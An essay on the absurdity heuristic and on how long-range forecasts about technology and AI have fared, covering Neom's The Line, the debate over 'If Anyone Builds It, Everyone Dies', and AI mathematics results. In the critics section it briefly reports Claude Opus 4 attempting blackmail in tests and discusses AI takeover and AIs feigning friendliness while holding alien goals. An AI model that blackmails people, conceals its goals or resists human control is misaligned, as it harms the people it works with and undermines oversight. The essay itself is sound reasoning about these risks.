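The commenter who had raised the objection later distinguished between "absurd" meaning implausible on the surface and "absurd" meaning very improbable, such as less than 1% likely. The commenter had only been defending surface implausibility as some evidence against a claim, and agreed that it could never by itself justify giving a prediction about the distant future such a low probability. The odds formula supports this. If 90% of false claims seem absurd, apparent absurdity can lower a claim's probability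 from 50% to 1% only if fewer than 1% of true claims seem absurd.

### How old forecasts turned out

The main studies of old forecasts show how often people who made bold predictions were right. They don't show what share of absurd claims come true, because they didn't record how absurd each forecast sounded at the time.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) comes closest to a direct test. It compares Americans' predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to it. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change. If unfamiliarity were strong evidence against a prediction, the predictions of no change should have been more accurate, although many of the predicted changes would not have sounded absurd.

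In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by that date. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, describes how Richard Albright later had eight experts grade the forecasts. The experts gave high marks to the business use of computers and low marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts, but about half that share came true.

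They also listed ten radical possibilities, including antigravity and interstellar travel, which they didn't believe would happen by 2000, "or perhaps ever". None of them had happened by 2000, so dismissing all ten was correct, but ten such easy cases are not much of a test.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports how ten senior US Army scientists judged 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. It also reviews earlier work, including a small study of forecasts about mental health care and *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted figures for an argument about AI forecasts. His *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022) reports on predictions that the firm Arb Research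 collected from the non-fiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

| Forecasts | Years ahead | Share judged right | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | 33 | About 45% | Muehlhauser |
| 81 military technologies | 20–30 | 76% (average score) | Kott and Perconti |
| 18 scenarios for mental health care | 30 | 72% | Kott and Perconti |
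| Asimov | 30 or more | About 50% | Karnofsky |
| Clarke | 30 or more | About 50% | Karnofsky |
| Heinlein | 30 or more | About 35% | Karnofsky |
| Long-term forecasts in Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | 14% | Kott and Perconti |

The last figure is so low partly because a forecast counted as correct only if the event happened close to the predicted date. The allowed error was 30% of the time between the forecast and that date, so a forecast for twenty years ahead could miss by at most six years. Experts in that study were better at predicting whether something would happen than when.

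The other rates are far above 15%. Anyone who had given each of Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations a 1% chance would have received about 300 bits of surprise, three times as many as someone who gave each a 50% chance. But Kahn and Wiener chose those innovations because they thought them likely. The lists left out ideas too strange for a serious forecaster to print, and most of those presumably failed. However, Kott and Perconti admit that they also did not count technologies that arrived unpredicted, and some of those would have sounded absurd in advance.

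The scores are rough. Heinlein earned some of his for predicting that there would be no time travel, an easy prediction for anyone using the absurdity heuristic. Kott and Perconti removed the "ifs" from forecasts and left out statements too vague to judge. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model grade some of Asimov's predictions by much the same rules as Arb's graders. The model and Arb's graders agreed on seven of the ten predictions both had picked out.

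Open Philanthropy also paid for a larger study, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). It took 769 forecasts from 16 documents that the client had chosen, and verified 435 of them. Forecasts at every time range beat an uninformed guess, which resembles the maximum-entropy baseline needed to test Yudkowsky's claim. However, Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, writes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he doesn't find its model of a random guess convincing. He adds that past forecasters rarely gave probabilities and often wrote too vaguely for anyone to grade them. One forecast from 1964, for instance, was that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be.

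These studies show that a 1% chance is too low for a typical forecast by someone who has thought about the subject. They can't show how often absurd claims in general turn out to be true, so they don't resolve the commenter's doubt about Yudkowsky's historical claim.

### Where to stop arguing

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, faced this problem after he mocked Neom, a huge development Saudi Arabia is planning on the Red Sea. Its centrepiece, The Line, was to be a city inside a pair of mirrored skyscrapers 170 kilometres long. Alexander's main argument was that a skyscraper as long as Ireland is absurd. A reader worried that he was just applying the absurdity heuristic, and Alexander, who holds several beliefs that other people find absurd, replied in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*.

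His defence is that every argument eventually relies on dismissing something as absurd. Suppose he calculated that The Line would cost ten times its budget. That would count against the project only if the Saudis couldn't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. He could study Saudi construction costs to show that they can't, but then he would be assuming that they have no secret building technology. He could look for evidence against that too, but the new argument would also have unproved premises. It is closed-minded to question no assumptions, but he has to stop somewhere because there are always more to question.

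Alexander thinks a writer addressing the public can stop arguing at the first point that readers accept. This rule doesn't help when readers disagree. He remembers looking for rebuttals to a book about extrasensory perception and finding only people who said it was absurd. The rule also doesn't help someone thinking alone, who might stop as early as the man who rejects evolution because he is sure that monkeys can't turn into humans.

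Alexander calls Yudkowsky's list of three circumstances "true as far as it goes", but says it only helps when someone else has already supplied the facts that contradict an intuition, and doesn't tell a person when to look for them. This seems right about the first two circumstances. The third does give some warning, since anyone can notice that a question is about fifty years from now.

The regress is less worrying than it looks, though. The claim that "the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else" draws on a lot of experience of what buildings cost, even if it may feel like a bare appeal to absurdity. In Yudkowsky's terms, it is the output of an intuitive model, whose record people can test without first proving each of its assumptions.

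That is the idea behind the first remedy in what Alexander calls "a mediocre answer", which is for people to write down predictions with probabilities and check how often they are right. If things they give a 1% chance happen a third of the time, they are stopping too soon. An error that large shows up quickly, because someone whose 1% estimates were accurate would have only about a one in 9,000 chance of seeing three of ten such claims come true. Smaller errors take much longer to find. Three out of a hundred would come true by luck about 8% of the time, so a person would need hundreds of predictions to tell 1% from 3%. Accuracy on next year's elections may also be a poor guide to how well someone judges the year 2076.

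He also recommends listening when trusted people object, and occasionally checking a belief that seems too obvious to check. His last suggestion is to ask why a claim has come up. Nobody needs a reason to dismiss the idea that a random number between one and a million will be 282,058. But a government said it would build The Line, so a sceptic has to explain why it would spend $500 billion on something impossible. Alexander's explanation is that the ruler is a megalomaniac whom people are afraid to contradict. He admits this resembles a kind of argument he hates, in which someone explains away an opponent's belief without showing it is false.

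So far The Line has gone much as he expected, although nobody has officially cancelled it. *The Line wird immer kleiner* (Hochwarth, 2026) reports that the original plan was for towers 500 metres high and nine million residents, but the developer now promises only to build in phases, according to demand. In April 2026, *Public Investment Fund backs Neom* (Foreman) reported cancelled tunnelling contracts and staff departures at The Line, although the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, which owns Neom, was keeping the wider project in its strategy. The fund's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, said that finishing The Line by 2030 was "good to have, but it's not a must-have" (*Saudi investment official says Neom projects delayed, not cancelled*, Ahram Online). In October, Reuters cited two sources who said that plans for a 46,000-seat stadium inside The Line were on hold indefinitely (*Saudi Arabia quietly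 shelving NEOM Stadium, one of 2034 World Cup venue*, Gulf Times, 2026).

Alexander deserves a little credit for this. If The Line is never built, someone who gave it a 1% chance will have done better than someone who gave it 10% by a factor of only 1.1. It would take about 24 correct dismissals like that to make up for one wrong one.

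## Strange-sounding AI scenarios

People can judge The Line using what they know about building costs, but an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own design and each improved version is better at making the next, resembles nothing anyone has seen. Some people start from the maxim that nothing unusual has ever happened and conclude that there won't be an intelligence explosion, because it sounds very unusual. Rob Bensinger (2013) tries to answer them in *Reality is weirdly normal*.

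Bensinger replies that the argument uses "unusual" in two senses. In the maxim, an unusual event is one that breaks the laws of nature, and none has ever happened. In the second step, "unusual" means unlike what people are used to, and such things happen all the time. As Bensinger puts it, "Everything is usual. Very nearly nothing is familiar." The inference fails because something can be unfamiliar and still obey the laws of nature, such as a teaspoonful of a neutron star that weighs over a billion tonnes.

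This applies the argument of *Think Like Reality* to something that hasn't happened. Commenters raised the same lottery objection, and Bensinger agreed that the maxim is hard to state in a way that is neither trivial nor false. It is trivial if it means that nothing has ever broken a law of nature, and false if it means that nothing rare has ever happened. An intelligence explosion could therefore be lawful and still never occur, just as a coin could lawfully land heads a thousand times in a row.

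### What counts as a conservative forecast

People often call a forecast about AI "conservative" when it predicts modest changes. Bensinger objected in 2023 that this confuses sounding normal with being robust to error. He borrowed Yudkowsky's 2001 example of a toll bridge, where a conservative planner estimating revenue assumes that half as many people as expected will drive across, while a conservative engineer designing the structure assumes that ten times as many will, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Bensinger thinks people building a technology to do everything humans can do should reason like the engineer.

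That advice is sensible, but it is about what to do rather than what to believe. An engineer might design for ten times the traffic she expects. Bensinger also said that extinction from AI shouldn't get much attention if it were very unlikely, so his advice only applies once someone has shown that the danger isn't negligible. He thought many researchers had already conceded this. In mid-2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 48% of those who replied gave at least a 10% chance to a long-run outcome as bad as human extinction. However, only about 17% replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply.

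A commenter thought Bensinger had misunderstood these researchers. The commenter wrote that many of them doubt that long abstract reasoning can support a strong conclusion without more direct evidence, and that the numbers they give on surveys don't describe anything they actually believe. If this is right, telling them that reality is often strange would do little good, because they would distrust an equally long argument for a boring conclusion.

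Arithmetic gives some support to the distrust of long arguments. If a conclusion needs six premises, and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion gets only 26%. But 26% is far from zero, and there may be other routes to the same conclusion. The commenter thinks many researchers leave such scenarios out altogether. An argument's length is a poor reason to do that, though it is a good reason to lower the scenario's probability.

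### "Just science fiction"

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue in the book that if anyone uses present methods to build a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task, it will kill everyone on Earth. They answer a common complaint about this in an online supplement, *Isn’t this AI stuff just science fiction?*

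Their main example is H. G. Wells, who described an atomic bomb in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. Wells's bomb burned for days instead of exploding all at once, but he had the general idea. In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt about building a real one. If Roosevelt had remembered the novel and dismissed the letter as science fiction, he would have been wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that novelists aren't reliably wrong, not that they are usually right. Wells also wrote about a time machine and a Martian invasion, so an idea's appearance in his novels was hardly evidence for or against it.

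Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the rule "nothing ever happens" works very well most of the time, but say it fails at some of the most important moments in history. Anyone with a strange forecast could say the same, so they need reasons to think AI is one of the exceptions, and they give two. The first is that machines that do research faster than people would speed up technology, and the second is that sufficiently capable machines would probably have their own goals. They think the future could stay normal only if machine intelligence never surpasses human intelligence.

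It seems right that the future will be weird, but "weird" describes nearly every outcome in which machines outthink people, including some very pleasant ones. The future can be reliably strange even if most specific strange forecasts are false, as with the twenty ways of lighting a home.

When a scenario sounds strange, people can also dismiss more than they have reason to. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that many people stop worrying about superintelligence in general because they find a rogue AI implausible. But an obedient AI might be just as dangerous if a doomsday cult asked it to design a virus. He also cites Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy's expertise came from chemical explosives, so his sense of what was normal was a poor guide to nuclear ones.

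### What the critics object to

Few of the book's critics reject its conclusion simply for being strange. John Horgan came close to doing so in an earlier interview, Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, where he counted Yudkowsky among the smart people whose beliefs he finds "preposterous", but he still asked him to explain them. The heading of The Spectator Australia's *The end is nigh* (2025) calls the book a blend of "third-rate sci-fi" and weak analysis. The middle of the book really is a science fiction story, about an AI called Sable that kills off humanity, so the phrase is not just a dismissal. The reviewer calls the argument "urgent" but complains that it is "not well developed".

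Critics more often complain about the evidence. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the book's thesis an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and finds only "a daisy chain of thought experiments". Someone who starts at 999 to 1 against the claim would need about 10 bits of evidence to reach even odds. Asking for that much evidence is fair if the starting odds are low for some reason beyond the claim sounding odd.

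Reason also argues that understanding a system doesn't give you the power to steer it, since an economist can understand markets without directing them, and that societies are too complex for even a superintelligence to predict. But it says that language models "have no ability to act in the world", which looks wrong now that companies sell them as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer.

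According to *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one reader was "really excited" about the book and hoped it would explain why experts are so concerned, but got "a completely abstract argument". The odd conclusion clearly wasn't the obstacle for this reader, which fits what the commenter told Bensinger about researchers.

The best version of this complaint is in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025). They ask that a theory about the motives of future AIs also predict something about present ones, not that anyone produce an example of a murderous superintelligence. They run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, so they have an interest in the matter, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

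Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AIs alien goals that only partly overlap with being helpful. Yet millions of people use AIs every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot trained to seem friendly will seem friendly whatever its goals are. Barnett and colleagues answer that someone who brings homemade cookies to the office could be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

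Yudkowsky and Soares do list some specific evidence, including blackmail by the AI model Claude Opus 4 and another model, Grok, calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues see these as human vices, better explained by a theory that AIs pick up human drives. They judge Yudkowsky's theory against a rival, which is his own standard from *Technical Explanation*.

Treating bad behaviour as evidence while largely discounting good behaviour can be consistent. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of attempting blackmail in some test if the theory of alien goals is true, and a 1% chance if a rival theory is true. An attempt would multiply the odds on alien goals by 5, while good behaviour would multiply them by 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.96. Each instance of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence against alien goals, and about 39 independent tests without blackmail would cancel one attempt. To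 use this defence, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to state such numbers before the tests, and Barnett and colleagues complain that the two make no clear predictions in advance.

Barnett and colleagues also dispute the theory itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which gave people tastes that nobody could have predicted, such as a liking for ice cream. But evolution can act only on genes, which don't contain what an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in an AI's network. Barnett and colleagues think this makes the results of training much easier to predict. They also expect a long period in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over the world, which would give people time to find and fix faults. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that fixes tested on a weak system will work on one that could defeat humanity.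 Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treats the matter as open, and an argument about weirdness seems unlikely to settle it.

### A forecast is not a fact

*Think Like Reality* is about confirmed facts, but an AI catastrophe is an unconfirmed prediction. A person who finds the prediction hard to believe may have a bad model of AI, or may have a good model and be right that the catastrophe won't happen. We don't yet know whether the theory or the intuition is wrong, which is the choice Yudkowsky presents.

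The argument can remove an objection, though. If someone has lowered a scenario's probability because it sounds odd, and then learns that true claims about the subject sound as odd as false ones, they should restore the original probability. They need other evidence to raise it further.

The same defence applies to every strange forecast. Suppose one person predicts that AI will have killed everyone by 2050, and another predicts that by then AI will have ended disease and ageing and humanity will be thriving. Both forecasts sound absurd, and they can't both come true. Since the defence works equally well for both, it can't show that either is likely.

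Yudkowsky once made a hopeful forecast of this kind. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed building a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, in time to save humanity from other technologies. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) reports that in 2001 his best guess for when AI would surpass humans was "probably around 2008 or 2010". The forecast was wrong, yet a defender could have correctly told anyone who called it absurd at the time that reality is often absurd.

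### How the forecasts turned out

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* One question was when an AI would be able to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, routinely and without help. The median estimate was a 50% chance by about 2060.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, participants estimated the probability that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave it 2.3%, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score. That was 5.4 bits of surprise for the superforecasters and 3.5 for the experts.

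A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had found it with the company's AI, Claude. He released it on 20 November in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Grace and colleagues had asked about an AI that worked without help and chose its own theorems, which is slightly different. But the Riemann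 hypothesis is far harder than a typical journal theorem, and the proof came more than thirty years before the researchers' date.

Forecasts of AI in general have also looked too slow. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report, a leading forecast of the early 2020s, centred on the 2050s for human-level AI. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that date "no longer seems plausible". Older forecasts were too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, which did happen, but decades later than they predicted. AI has also done unusually well in mathematics, so it isn't a fair sample of all the strange things people have predicted for AI.

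One of Yudkowsky's own predictions failed conspicuously. In the 1999 passage that Garfinkel quotes, he guessed that nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) gives a slightly different version, in which he claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by that date.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky wrote that without intervention his projection of the future "ends with the world being destroyed by nanotechnological weapons". He thought most people would probably be casualties and saw a significant chance that everyone would die. He has since recalled another forecast he made in 1999, of "nanowar, before 2015".

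The Guardian therefore merges two claims, both of which failed. Yudkowsky's forecast assumed that nobody would build a superintelligence first, and nobody did, so the forecast still failed. He had originally given nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, which left at most 5% for any later date. Its failure to arrive by 2020 therefore gave him at least 4.3 bits of surprise, about as large a miss as those over the Olympiad.

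Yudkowsky was about twenty when he wrote the plan, and he later called everything he had written up to 2002 "completely obsolete". Garfinkel admits that he cherry-picked his examples. But in a follow-up comment he rejects the comparison with a silly school essay, because Yudkowsky founded an organisation and spent years of his career on this belief, and because the belief closely resembles Yudkowsky's present forecast about AI. Garfinkel's reply seems fair. The failure is a reason to discount Yudkowsky's confidence, but it isn't evidence of a specific mistake in his current argument. As The Guardian says, someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". Counting past predictions of extinction can't settle the question either, since nobody would be left to record a correct one.

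AI's success in mathematics is good evidence about what AI will be able to do, but much weaker evidence about whether AI will kill everyone. Suppose someone raises their estimate of the chance that machines will surpass people at most mental work by 2050 from 40% to 90%. If they think such machines would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, their estimate of the risk rises from 20% to 45%. If they think the chance would be 1%, it rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. The mathematical results change the estimate of what machines will be able to do, but Yudkowsky and his critics mostly disagree about how likely such machines would be to kill everyone. That depends on what goals the machines would have, whether people could correct them and who would win a conflict. Nobody can check an AI's goals the way a computer can check a proof in Lean, line by line.

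The tournament's superforecasters and experts also disagreed about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters put it at 0.38% and the experts at 3%. The experts had come closer on the Olympiad, but one question about a mathematics contest is weak evidence that their extinction forecast is better. Even a forecaster who is right about a technology can be wrong about its consequences. Wells described the atomic bomb 31 years before anyone exploded one, but in his novel the survivors of an atomic war set up a world government.
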